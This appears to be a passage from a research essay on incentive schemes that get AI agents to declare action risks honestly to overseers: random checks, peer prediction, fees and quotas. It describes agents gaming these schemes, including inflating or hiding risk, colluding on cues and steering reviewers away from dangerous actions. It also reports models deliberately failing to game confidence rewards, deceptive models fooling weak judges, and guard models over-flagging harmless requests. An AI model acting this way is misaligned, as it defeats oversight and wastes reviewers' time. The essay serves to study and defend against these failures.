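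Checking less often makes the noise worse. At a checking rate of 0.1%, a harmless action declared at 100% would receive a penalty of 1,000 whenever the overseer checked it. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of some action approaches zero.

Large single penalties are also awkward in training, where developers may cap them. Suppose they cap each penalty at 10 while using the weight of 20. Any report from just above 5% up to about 29% then receives the same penalty of 10 after harm, so an agent facing a 10% risk does best to declare barely more than 5%. A designer who needs a cap should check more often instead of using such a large weight.

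Random checks can replace the missing outcomes, but as Lovén and colleagues point out, the checks don't remove the agent's stake in getting approval. The designer has to deal with that stake separately.

### Checking without doing the damage

In the original method, the decision maker learns what an action does by taking it. If the overseer let 5% of the actions declared high-risk run, it would expect 0.9 extra harms per 1,000 actions, more than half of them from the dangerous actions. Chen and colleagues concede that a threat to take bad actions at random may not be credible. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that a model needs a lot of training data to learn from very rare checks.

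But the arithmetic only requires that the overseer learn the outcome with a known probability. The overseer can test the action where it can't do damage, for example by running a deletion on a copy of the database or sending a message to a dummy mail server. The test can happen hours later, since the real action stays blocked.

A sandbox can't show every harm. For example, it can show that a message contains private data, but not what a stranger would have done with it. An expert can judge such cases, ideally before seeing the agent's declaration, but the agent will learn to predict the expert's mistakes as well. Suppose an expert catches every harmful action but also calls 10% of harmless ones harmful. An action with a true risk of 10% will then be judged harmful 19% of the time, so the agent scores best by reporting 19%. An overseer can correct for this after measuring the expert's error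 rate.

An overseer can avoid randomizing by using Hudson's method of scoring predictors against each other. Suppose two agents declare the risk of the same action, and the overseer lets it run if either declares a low enough risk. If the first agent exaggerates a 1% risk as 60% and the second honestly declares 1%, the action runs. The first agent's expected Brier penalty is about 0.36 and the second's is about 0.01, and the second agent is credited with the difference. An agent that understates the risk of a dangerous action loses to an honest rival in the same way.

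In a toy environment, Hudson found that training on this competition removed manipulative habits the models had already learned. But the main theorem assumes that both agents know the true probabilities. A real agent that is wrongly confident could let a dangerous action through before scoring corrected its confidence.

### Scoring against an assessor's rating

An assessor can rate every action, including blocked ones, whose outcomes are never observed. But an agent scored against those ratings learns to predict the ratings rather than the harm. In Aegis, the agent would learn to declare a harmless email lookup dangerous because the assessor rated it that way.

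Even a good assessor causes this problem when it knows less than the agent. Suppose the agent has confirmed that a folder has a backup, but the assessor can't see this and rates the risk of deleting it at 10%. The agent scores best by declaring 10% too, so the score discourages it from using what only it knows.

Assessors can also be easy to deceive. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had language models judge answers from models that were either honest or instructed to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores identified the honest answers less accurately than random guessing. The study tested answers to questions, not risk declarations, but an overseer that uses a small assessor for a powerful agent has a similar gap in size.

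An assessor is more useful as a supplement to random checks. Let *A* be the penalty the agent's report would get on average if the assessor's rating were correct, and let *X* be the penalty the check produces. The overseer charges

$$A + 20\,(X-A)$$

for a checked action and *A* for an unchecked one. The average is the expected value of *X*, however wrong the assessor is, because the 5% of checks cancel its errors. The assessor only has to produce its rating without seeing the declaration.

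Adding an accurate assessor can greatly reduce the noise in the penalties of an agent that exaggerates. If the agent declares 100% for all 1,000 actions, its total penalty from checks alone averages 973, with a standard deviation of about 136. The assessor lowers the standard deviation to about 21, because the agent is penalized right away for each exaggerated routine action instead of occasionally receiving a huge penalty.

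### Audits and credible penalties

An auditor can check what the agent knew when it made the declaration, rather than what the action would have done. The session log might show, for example, that the agent had confirmed the backup before declaring HIGH. This is fairer than penalizing every high declaration when the action turns out to be harmless. On average, 82 of an honest agent's 100 high declarations are for harmless actions, so checking 5% of them would penalize the agent about four times for reasonable warnings.

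Economists have studied audits of this kind since Townsend's 1979 model of costly verification, in which a lender can pay to check what a borrower reports. Mookherjee and Png later analyzed random audits. If exaggerating gains the agent *g* and an audit catches it with probability 5%, the penalty must be at least 20*g* to deter it, and halving the number of audits doubles that minimum.

The penalty also has to be credible. In training, developers can subtract any number from the reward, but a deployed model with fixed weights won't learn from a numerical penalty. The overseer can reduce its autonomy or replace it, but this matters only if the agent or its developer cares. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) studied a related problem in which a principal decides who gets a valuable good and can check claims at a cost but can't use payments. If the overseer can withhold only autonomy, and that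 autonomy is worth less to the agent than 20*g*, auditing 5% of declarations won't deter exaggeration.

The threat to keep auditing may not be credible either. Once agents report honestly, audits find nothing and still take an expert's time, so a busy overseer will be tempted to skip them. Skipping would be harder if software chose the actions to audit at random and withheld the agent's score until someone filed the audit result.

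### Asking other agents

Peer prediction scores reports without using outcomes. Several agents report on the same action, and each earns a reward based on how its report relates to the others'. In the original version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, a proper scoring rule rewards a report for how well it predicts another agent's report. If the others are honest, an agent maximizes its expected reward by being honest too. The method's weakness is that it also has other equilibria, some of which give agents higher rewards.

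A simpler version, which gives each agent 1 point when their two reports match and 0 when they don't, shows why. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are risky, and each agent independently recognizes whether an action is risky 95% of the time. Honest agents then agree on 90.5% of actions. If both always declare "high", they agree on every action. Neither has a reason to change, because an agent that declares "low" while its peer declares "high" scores 0.

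*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes this advantage by using several tasks at once. Its method scores two agents on whether they agree about an action, minus the agreement expected by chance from how often each says "high" on other actions. If both agents always say "high", they agree every time, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they score zero. The honest agents each say "high" 14% of the time. Two agents answering at random at that rate would agree on 75.9% of actions. The honest agents agree on 90.5%, so they score 0.905 − 0.759, or about 0.146 per action.

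Always saying "high" is still an equilibrium, since an agent whose peers do so scores zero on average whatever it reports. But agents score lower in this equilibrium than in the honest one. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each task has even a small chance of including a trusted evaluator who reports truthfully, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to more than two possible reports, so it can handle LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. In this version, no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, and blind strategies always score lower.

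Rare dangers weaken the incentive. If *h* is the share of risky actions and *q* the agents' accuracy, the expected reward for honesty is

$$2(2q-1)^2\,h(1-h)$$

At the same 95% accuracy, it falls from 0.146 to 0.032 if only 20 of the 1,000 actions are risky, and to 0.0016 if only one is. The designer can raise it by multiplying the payments, but that also multiplies the noise.

A harder problem arises when agents can agree by relying on a superficial cue. Suppose every agent declares "high" exactly when a command contains the word "delete", and 20% of commands do. The agents always agree, while chance would produce agreement on 68% of actions, so each scores 0.32. That is more than twice the score for careful, honest judgment, and it takes no effort. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade essays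 by length or grammar without reading them. It proves that when such cues exist, no general scoring method based only on the agents' reports can guarantee that honesty gives every agent its highest score.

Copies of one model are especially poor peers. They have the same training, so they are likely to notice the same cues and make the same mistakes, and they can settle on the same convention without communicating. In the example above, suppose the second agent is an exact copy of the first and always gives the same report. Both are still right only 95% of the time, but their reward rises from 0.146 to 0.241 because they now make the same errors and so agree on every action.

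Some evidence suggests that copies can still help. Qiu and colleagues used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model as participants and told one to deceive. A much smaller model scored each answer by how well it helped predict the others. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to lie. However, most of the copies answered honestly, and the questions were on subjects like mathematics and law. The paper's theorems cover one participant deceiving alone, not several colluding. Agents that all face a one-sided penalty have the same reason to say "high", so this success may not carry over to them.

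### Trusted checks or peers

Gao and colleagues also compared peer prediction with a simpler method, which rewards an agent for matching a trusted evaluator on a random share of tasks and gives it a flat reward on the rest. They found that the simpler method needed fewer trusted checks to guarantee that honesty earned the highest reward than any suitable peer method they knew of. Under the simpler method, an agent's best report also doesn't depend on what it thinks the others will do. The researchers had used such a system for student grading in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

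Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. Gao and colleagues disagree partly because their model lets agents coordinate on irrelevant cues, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh give each agent a single kind of information about a task. Commands are full of irrelevant cues, so the model from Gao and colleagues seems closer to an AI agent's situation. The cost of checking also matters, because one expert can cost far more than several ordinary raters. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) therefore rates peer methods by the share of tasks an overseer would have to check to do equally well.

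Peers can still help an overseer decide which declarations to check. If an agent declares an action dangerous but a different company's model rates it safe, the overseer might check that declaration with a probability of 20% and give the result a weight of 5. The rest would keep a probability of 5% and a weight of 20. The agent's expected score stays the same, and the expert spends more time on declarations that another model's rating contradicts.

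## Charging for high-risk declarations or limiting their number

Random checks and comparisons with other agents help an overseer find out whether a warning was justified. The overseer can also discourage needless warnings without knowing which ones were justified, by charging a fee for every high-risk declaration or limiting how many the agent can make.

### Flat fees and refundable fees

Suppose the agent pays a fee *f* whenever it declares "high", and a penalty *m* whenever an action it declared low does harm. As with a delay that the agent dislikes, "high" is the better choice when the true risk *p* is large enough that

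$$p > \frac{f}{m}$$

The reporting fee that Takáts proposed for banks works the same way. With a fee of 1 and a penalty of 20, the threshold is 5%, and the agent in the running example declares the 100 riskier actions high. The overseer only has to notice harm from actions it let run, so the rule still works if the overseer blocks every action the agent declares high.

If the overseer refunds the fee when a warning proves right, declaring "high" costs (1 − *p*)*f* on average. The threshold becomes *f*/(*f*+*m*), the same as with a penalty for false alarms. At low thresholds, the refund hardly changes what the agent does:

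| Fee as a share of the miss penalty | Threshold with a flat fee | Threshold with a refundable fee |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 200% | the agent never warns | 67% |

The refund matters most when the designer has set the fee too high, because an agent that is certain of harm can still report it and get the fee back. But to decide whether to refund the fee, the overseer has to learn what the flagged actions would have done, which is often impossible if it blocked them. A refund also means the agent gains when the harm it predicted happens. And it removes the fee for correct warnings, even though they take time to review, as false ones do.

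### Setting the fee from the cost of a review

The simplest method is to charge the agent what its choices cost the overseer. If a review costs 1, a harm costs 50 and a review always prevents the harm, the fee should be 1 and the miss penalty 50. The agent then flags 100 actions, paying 100 in fees and an expected 450 in penalties. The total of 550 is also the overseer's expected cost, and flagging a different set of actions would not lower it.

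If reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions they see, a review prevents half as much harm. The miss penalty should then drop from 50 to 25, which raises the threshold from 2% to 4%. Keeping it at 50 would lead the agent to request reviews that aren't worth the reviewer's time.

The fee also has to be higher when reviewers are short of time. Suppose a harm costs 200 and the overseer can do only 100 reviews. At a fee of 1, the agent flags all 1,000 actions, because even a routine one has an expected harm of 2. At any fee between 2 and 20, it flags only the 100 riskier ones. An overseer who doesn't know these figures could raise the fee gradually until reviewers have time for all the warnings.

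Raising the fee too far suppresses real warnings. Above 20, the agent stops flagging doubtful actions, and expected misses rise from 9 to 17. Above 100, it flags nothing, not even an action with a 50% chance of harm. False alarms fall from 82 to 10 and then to zero, so an overseer who looked only at them would think the fee was working better. The overseer should therefore watch how often actions declared low-risk cause harm, although that rate takes longer to become clear.

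The fee adds to any loss a warning already causes the agent. If the agent loses 50 for a miss and 6 from the delay after a warning, its threshold is 12% even without a fee, and it already leaves the doubtful actions unflagged. To reduce the total loss from a warning to 1, the overseer would have to credit the agent 5 for each one.

### Patent applicants and the fee for long lists

US patent applicants have long faced a one-sided penalty. They must tell the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) about any earlier publications or inventions they know of ("prior art") that bear on whether their own invention deserves a patent. Leaving out something important can make the patent unenforceable and get the lawyer disciplined, while citing too much used to cost very little. The standard advice, according to Borella and Rich (2024), was "when in doubt, cite it".

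About 13% of patent applications cite more than 50 items, according to the USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). A few cite thousands or tens of thousands. The office gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to deal with long lists, at a cost of $10 million. In 2006 it proposed requiring applicants who submitted more than twenty items to explain the relevance of each, but never adopted the proposal.

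Since January 19, 2025, applicants have paid according to the total number of items they cite in an application:

| Items cited | Total fee | Share of applications before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| up to 50 | none | 87% |
| 51 to 100 | $200 | 5% |
| 101 to 200 | $500 | 4% |
| more than 200 | $800 | 4% |

Applicants pay a fee only when they cite the 51st, 101st and 201st items on a list. An applicant who has already cited 201 can add ten thousand more for free. The fees are also small compared with the legal risk. If a patent is worth $1 million, paying $300 to cite the 101st item is worthwhile whenever leaving it out adds more than a 0.03% chance that the applicant will lose the patent. Borella and Rich advise applicants to pay the few hundred dollars.

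Sorting the references can cost more than the fee. An applicant with 300 references saves $800 by cutting the list to 50, which is less than $3 for each reference considered. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would use up that saving by spending 24 seconds on each one. For this reason, the National Law Review expects the fee to have limited impact in biotechnology. Dan Feigelson, commenting on the article by Borella and Rich, knew of no practitioner who would do the sorting, because the risk of a malpractice claim is too high.

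Applicants can also cite fewer documents without judging which are relevant. Borella and Rich suggest citing one long product manual in place of several shorter documents, and asking search firms to return only the most relevant results. The second suggestion is more worrying, because applicants don't have to disclose what they don't know about. An agent would have the same reason not to look for danger if the overseer charged for warnings and penalized only the harms the agent knew might happen. The overseer can avoid this by penalizing every missed harm, including those the agent didn't foresee.

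The USPTO did not expect a large impact. It mainly wanted applicants with long lists to pay more of the cost, though it hoped some would leave out irrelevant items. It also reminded them that the law doesn't require them to submit marginal material. Since 2011, the federal appeals court for patents has treated omitted information as material only if the office would have refused the claim had it known about it. This should reduce applicants' fear of leaving something out, but long lists were still common more than a decade later.

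There is little direct evidence of what the disclosure fee has changed. JD Supra's *Strategic Prosecution in 2026* still describes shorter lists only as a possibility. The closest data concern a different fee, which applicants pay for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers) above 20. Patently-O's *Twenty and Done* (2026) reports that 28% of patents issued in 2025 had exactly 20 claims, up from 6% in 2005. So applicants do respond to a charge on every extra item, at least when dropping an item doesn't put the whole patent at risk. The disclosure fee gives them a much weaker reason to cut items, because it isn't charged on every extra item and leaving one out can put the whole patent at risk.

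If an applicant submits a list without the right fee, the office files it but the examiner doesn't consider it. Copying that part of the rule would be dangerous, so an overseer should subtract the fee from the agent's score and still act on the warning.

### AI-written security reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. They used to pay $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. "That's why every report is labeled critical", lead developer Daniel Stenberg said in a talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. With language models, reports took almost no effort to write, and the share that described real security flaws fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Stenberg also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI,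 but people admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped.

The project ended the payments on February 1, 2026, but the reports kept coming, so money clearly wasn't the only reason people sent them. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the volume doubled again after curl changed its reporting system in March, while the share of reports confirmed as flaws recovered to about 15%. Better AI tools probably explain much of that recovery, so it is hard to tell what effect ending the payments had.

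Accurate reports still take the maintainers' time. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg puts the work at "hours to days per issue" and notes that better reports take longer. A refundable fee would not charge for that work.

A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the flaw was real. Reporters would break even at a 50% chance of being right, so the fee would have discouraged typical reports even in the period when one in six was real. Those reporters would have needed a $60 payment to break even.

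Reports can also be exaggerated when nobody is paying for them. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The service rated 44 of them low in severity. The maintainers confirmed only 11% as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). A fee on HIGH ratings would have missed this exaggeration, which was in calling the bugs vulnerabilities, so the fee has to apply to whichever label gets the reviewer's attention.

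curl has since turned to rationing. From October 26, its security team handles only HIGH and CRITICAL reports privately and asks people to post lesser ones in public. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the team had been able to judge over 90% of submissions to be below HIGH quickly. It also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so nobody has to find out.

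### How a quota makes an agent choose

A quota limits how often an agent can make each report. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) provides the main theoretical argument for quotas. In one of its examples, two people vote on a question, and a tie should go to whoever cares more. If they vote on only one question, both will claim to care a lot. But if they vote on two questions and each can claim strong feelings on only one, each does best to choose the question that matters more to them.

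In the general version, the agent faces many similar decisions and must make each report as often as it is expected to be true. Since the totals are fixed, the agent can lie only by swapping reports between decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, under certain conditions, swapping doesn't benefit the agent.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, 80 are doubtful and the rest are routine. It is penalized only for misses, but can rate at most 100 of them HIGH. Flagging a routine action instead of a dangerous one adds 0.49 to its expected misses, so it does best to flag the 20 dangerous actions and the 80 doubtful ones, as an honest agent would. Without the quota, the same penalty would lead it to flag everything. The overseer could also get the agent to separate the dangerous actions from the doubtful ones by allowing 20 HIGH, 80 MEDIUM and 900 LOW ratings.

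This works only if the agent seeks more scrutiny for riskier actions. An agent that mostly prioritizes finishing its most valuable tasks might try to keep reviewers away from the dangerous ones. If it used its 100 high-risk declarations on routine actions, 26 of the 27 expected harms would go unflagged, and the number of warnings would still look normal.

*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) shows that the overseer's rule must not let the agent gain by reshuffling its reports. If a rule fails this test, payments that depend on the reports can't fix it either. The designer then has to change what the agent wants, for example by penalizing harm more heavily.

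Even a willing agent has to misreport sometimes, because the number of risky actions varies. If each action has a 10% chance of being doubtful or dangerous, the count in a batch of 1,000 will typically be 9 or 10 away from 100. In a batch of 100, it will typically be 3 away from 10, which is a larger share of the batch. Jackson and Sonnenschein found that the share of forced lies shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. (A 2022 correction loosened one of their bounds but left the theorem standing.)

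Ball and Kattwinkel calculated that if a doctor prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a quota, at most 10% of the patients will get the wrong drug on average. If the doctor has many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by a percentage point, fewer than 2% will.

### A batch with 200 dangerous actions

An agent's risks often come in clusters. Suppose it spends a day moving databases, and its next 1,000 actions include 200 dangerous ones, 80 doubtful ones and 720 routine ones. The expected number of harms rises from 27 to about 115. The table compares the quota with a fee of 1 and a miss penalty of 20, and adds a quiet batch with 20 doubtful actions and 980 routine ones:

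| Batch | High declarations under the fee | Misses under the fee | High declarations under the quota | Misses under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 100 | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| 200 dangerous actions | 280 | 7 | 100 | 65 |
| quiet | 20 | 10 | 100 | 9 |

Under the quota, the overseer gets 100 warnings in every batch. In the dangerous batch, half of the dangerous actions go through as low-risk. In the quiet batch, the agent uses 80 of its 100 warnings on routine actions.

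But if the overseer still has time for only 100 reviews under the fee, it has to pick them from 280 warnings that all look the same, and a random choice covers about 39 of the expected harms. Under the quota, the agent flags only dangerous actions, so the 100 reviews cover 50. The fee is safer if the other 180 flagged actions can wait, but if they can't, the quota makes better use of the reviews.

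With three levels, a shortage of HIGH ratings causes a shortage of MEDIUM ratings, an effect Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". The agent has only 20 HIGH ratings for 200 dangerous actions, so it gives the 80 MEDIUM ratings to dangerous actions too and labels the last 100 LOW. It then has to label all 80 doubtful actions LOW as well. The batch has 180 more dangerous actions than the quota allows, but 260 actions get the wrong label.

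The overseer can still notice that something has changed, because about half of the actions it reviews would do harm, up from the usual 18%. It could suspend the quota whenever that share jumps.

Setting a fee requires knowing how much the agent cares about it compared with everything else the agent wants, whereas setting a quota requires knowing how many risky actions to expect. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) looks for the rules that do best in the worst case when someone delegates many decisions to an agent with unknown preferences. Quotas and similar rules do well by this standard, and payments add nothing, since the agent might ignore them or care only about them. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) similarly finds that quotas on the receiver's decisions are optimal even when the receiver knows neither the sender's preferences nor what information the sender could provide.

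A quota therefore works better for an agent with steady work and unclear motives, and a fee works better when the work varies but the designer controls the agent's incentives. A deployed model with fixed weights may not respond to a fee at all, but software can still enforce a quota by rejecting "high" declarations once the model reaches its limit.

### Rankings, saved allowances and emergencies

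The overseer could also ask the agent to rank all 1,000 actions from most dangerous to safest. Frankel shows that this forced ranking has the best worst-case outcome of any rule when the agent sees every case before anyone decides and both sides want stronger responses to more serious cases. The agent may want far more scrutiny than the overseer does, but it can't get more by changing the order.

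A ranking doesn't show how dangerous the actions are. The action ranked 150th is routine in the usual batch but has a 50% chance of harm in the dangerous one. An overseer with flexible hours can work down the list until they stop finding much harm, so the number of reviews adjusts to the batch. But most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so a full ranking is practical only when the agent can plan its actions in advance, as when it has a long list of files to delete.

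Frankel's budget rule fixes the total but not the individual numbers, like a rule that lets a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is a B. Here the agent could state any probabilities that add up to 27 over the 1,000 actions. Suppose it wants every report to be 20 points too high, and its loss is the square of each report's distance from that target. Its best choice is then to report the true probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%.

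The budget also works fairly well on the dangerous day. The same agent would declare the 200 dangerous actions at 13.5% each and everything else at zero. Those figures are wrong, but an overseer who reviews anything above 5% would still review all 200. The budget works less well with an agent that wants to double every risk. In the usual batch, that agent would report 0%, 11% and 91%. For agents that may lean towards extreme reports, Frankel suggests also fixing the sum of the squared reports.

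If actions arrive one at a time, the agent has to decide whether to use a high declaration before it knows what comes next. Setting the limit over a longer period reduces the number of risky actions that arrive after the allowance has run out. If risky actions occur at random, this will happen to about 12 in every 1,000 actions when the agent gets 10 high declarations per 100 actions, and to about 4 when it gets a single allowance of 100 for all 1,000. But an agent that runs out early has to declare even a 50% risk as low, and one with 30 declarations left for the last 30 actions can declare them all high.

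Letting the agent carry over unused declarations gives it a reason not to waste them on routine actions. If it has saved 100 when the dangerous day comes, it can flag all 200 dangerous actions, and expected misses fall from 65 to 15. The overseer should limit the savings, or the agent could build up enough to flag everything for days. The overseer should also count declarations for the whole task, not for each agent, because an agent that can start other agents could get a fresh allowance that way, much as Stenberg found that people he banned could come back with a new account the next day.

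An emergency exception lets the agent exceed the quota when it has to. If exceptions carry no charge, an agent that is penalized only for misses will call everything an emergency. Requiring a written reason for each exception, as the patent office once proposed, would do little to stop a language model, because it can easily write a thousand reasons, which the overseer would then have to read.

Charging for high declarations beyond a limit works better. Suppose the first 100 are free, each further one carries a penalty of 5, and a miss carries a penalty of 20. The agent then makes an extra high declaration only when the risk is above 25%. On the dangerous day, it flags all 200 dangerous actions but not the doubtful ones. The overseer could also check every declaration beyond the first 100 independently, which would be practical because the usual batch would have none.

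## What language models do under such incentives

Fees, quotas and scoring rules all depend on the assumption that an agent will report whatever earns it the most reward. A direct test would be to train a language model with only a penalty for under-declaring risk and see whether it declares high risk for everything. None of the eleven studies below ran that experiment, so their evidence about one-sided penalties is indirect. Several measure a model's confidence in an answer rather than the risk of an action. For those studies, declared risk is one minus the stated confidence, as in the model of approval gates, so an overconfident model under-declares risk.

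### Training models to state their confidence

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B) with reinforcement learning. Each model answered questions and stated a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reward depended on that confidence and on whether the answer was right.

When the reward was the Brier score alone, the 3B model learned to get almost everything wrong. Its accuracy on the easy problems in BigMath, a mathematics dataset, was 0.03%, compared with 95% for a copy rewarded only for right answers. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a perfect Brier score, and it is much easier to be sure of being wrong than of being right. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The agent in the discussion of approval gates behaves similarly when it picks a more dangerous action because the outcome is easier to predict.

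The obvious fix is to reward right answers as well. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the Brier score has weight *k*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right and honestly says so, its expected reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the model does better to try only when *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*. With *k* = 2, it does better to fail on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 50%. With *k* = 1, it always does better to try.

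The clearest test used HotpotQA-Modified, a set of reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source texts. The 3B model got these shares right:

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right answers only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| right answers and Brier score | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| right answers and double Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
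| right answers and logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the double Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the formula, because failing more often earns a higher reward than answering correctly when questions are hard. Sometimes the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is milder than making up a wrong answer but earns the same reward.

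The incentive didn't always have this effect. The double Brier score drove accuracy to almost zero on the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, but on BigMath, another mathematics dataset, it barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A reward can therefore favor a bad strategy without the model learning it, at least in a training run of this length.

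Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that an honest model's expected reward rise with its chance of success. They call this property "best effort". For the formula above, it means *k* can't exceed 1, which is the same condition as the minimum harm penalty for an agent that controls the outcome. The seven confidence rewards with this property mostly kept accuracy close to that of the model rewarded only for right answers. An exception was the reward that leans furthest towards underconfidence, where the trained model got 33% of easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53% for the model rewarded only for right answers. So the property removes the reason to fail on purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

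The shape of a penalty can also affect what a model reports. The same seven rewards are all strictly proper, but some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size, and others do the opposite. After training, the models' stated confidence generally leaned in the direction the reward penalized less. (Qwen 3 on DeepMath was an exception, probably because many of its responses had the wrong format.) This supports the idea of a tailored score, which makes an agent somewhat cautious without giving it a reason to exaggerate.

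The model rewarded only for right answers became the most overconfident of all. Its reward ignored stated confidence, so every confidence level earned the same reward. I take this as a warning about ties like those in the Aegis gap check, because these models defaulted to declaring too little risk.

A direct test of the one-sided penalty would need only a small change to this setup. The reward would be 1 for a right answer and −*c* for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. The expected reward is then

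$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is highest at *c* = 0 for every question, and it still rises with *p*. The theory therefore predicts a model that tries its best on every question and always reports zero confidence. None of the rewards Tan and colleagues tested has this shape, and the BigMath result is a reason not to assume the prediction holds.

### Selecting the best of several answers

Lovén and colleagues tested their theory of approval gates without training a model. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming up to 32 times each. A program then picked the answer with the highest payoff, which was a Brier score plus a bonus if the confidence cleared a gate. The 540 configurations combined six sample counts, six bonus sizes, three gates and five random seeds.

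Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With a bonus four times the weight of the Brier score, the penalty was 41% higher than without the bonus. Inflation grew with the bonus and leveled off once the bonus equaled the weight on accuracy.

The theory of a sharp gate also predicts a cluster of reports just above the limit. With the gate at 70%, the researchers looked at questions the model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. About 66% of the selected reports on these questions were between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer to choose from. Picking one of the 32 at random also gave 19%, so the payoff caused the cluster. Its exact location is less certain, because when Lovén and colleagues changed the selection rule to fit an assumption in one of their theorems, the cluster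 disappeared at the two lower gates and the selected reports moved towards the top of the range.

Inflation was far greater on questions below the gate than on those above it, which matched one of the five predictions. This is weaker evidence about gates than it seems, because the model was already overconfident on hard questions and the same difference appeared when the program picked at random.

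All five results held up in Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, two models from other developers. The tendency for inflation to grow with the size of the bonus was weaker in both but still statistically significant.

The experiment chose among the model's samples rather than training the model, so its weights never changed. The model had no information about the bonus, and the program had access to the correct answers. The experiment shows that the payoff favors inflated reports when the model happens to produce them. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training would make such reports more common.

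The researchers also calculated the confidence figures from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. In an earlier run that used stated confidence, the model gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, whether or not they were right. If risk declarations from a model like this follow the same pattern, they would pool at the low end of the scale, and a penalty for under-declaring would at first be an improvement.

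### How models learn to be too cautious

Models can learn to warn too often even without a one-sided penalty. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that labels a user's request harmful or harmless and briefly explains why. They first fine-tuned it to imitate labeled examples. With more examples, it recognized harmful requests better but also flagged more harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label with a matching explanation and 0 otherwise.

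The last two columns of the table apply the error rates to the 1,000 actions in the running example, of which 27 are harmful on average. These figures count every error as a wrong label, although some errors were mismatched explanations.

| Training | Harmless requests right | Harmful requests right | False alarms per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 69.0% | 97.8% | 302 | 0.6 |
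| then reinforcement learning with one new dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% | 241 | 1.1 |
| with seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% | 121 | 4.2 |
| with balanced categories as well | 95.1% | 86.0% | 48 | 3.8 |

The first model would flag about 328 actions, more than three times what the overseer can review, while the last would flag about 71. Two of the established guard models in the comparison are also strongly biased towards warnings. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 96% of harmful requests but only 57% of harmless ones.

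Both imitation training and the later reward penalized wrong labels in either direction, including false alarms. The mix of training examples probably matters more than the penalty. About half of the examples were harmful, far above the 2.7% in the running example, and the model did better once it was trained on a wider and more balanced range of harmless requests. An overseer who finds an agent flagging everything should therefore check the training data before concluding that the penalty is the cause.

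High training rewards can also hide the problem. When the harmless requests in reinforcement learning resembled those from the imitation stage, the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but did worse on new harmless requests. Huang and colleagues also tried a reward that counted matching keywords, but the model could score well by labeling a request harmful while giving reasons to consider it harmless. Scoring the risk level and the justification separately could produce the same mismatch.

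Safety training of chatbots comes closer to a one-sided penalty. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) rewards a model for safe answers to harmful prompts. A refusal is always safe, so a model trained only on those prompts could refuse everything without losing any reward. To prevent this, the paper mixes in harmless prompts and rewards helpful answers to them, which works like a penalty for false alarms. Over-refusal is only a rough guide to over-declaration, though, because a refusal denies the user an answer, whereas a HIGH label may not stop anything.

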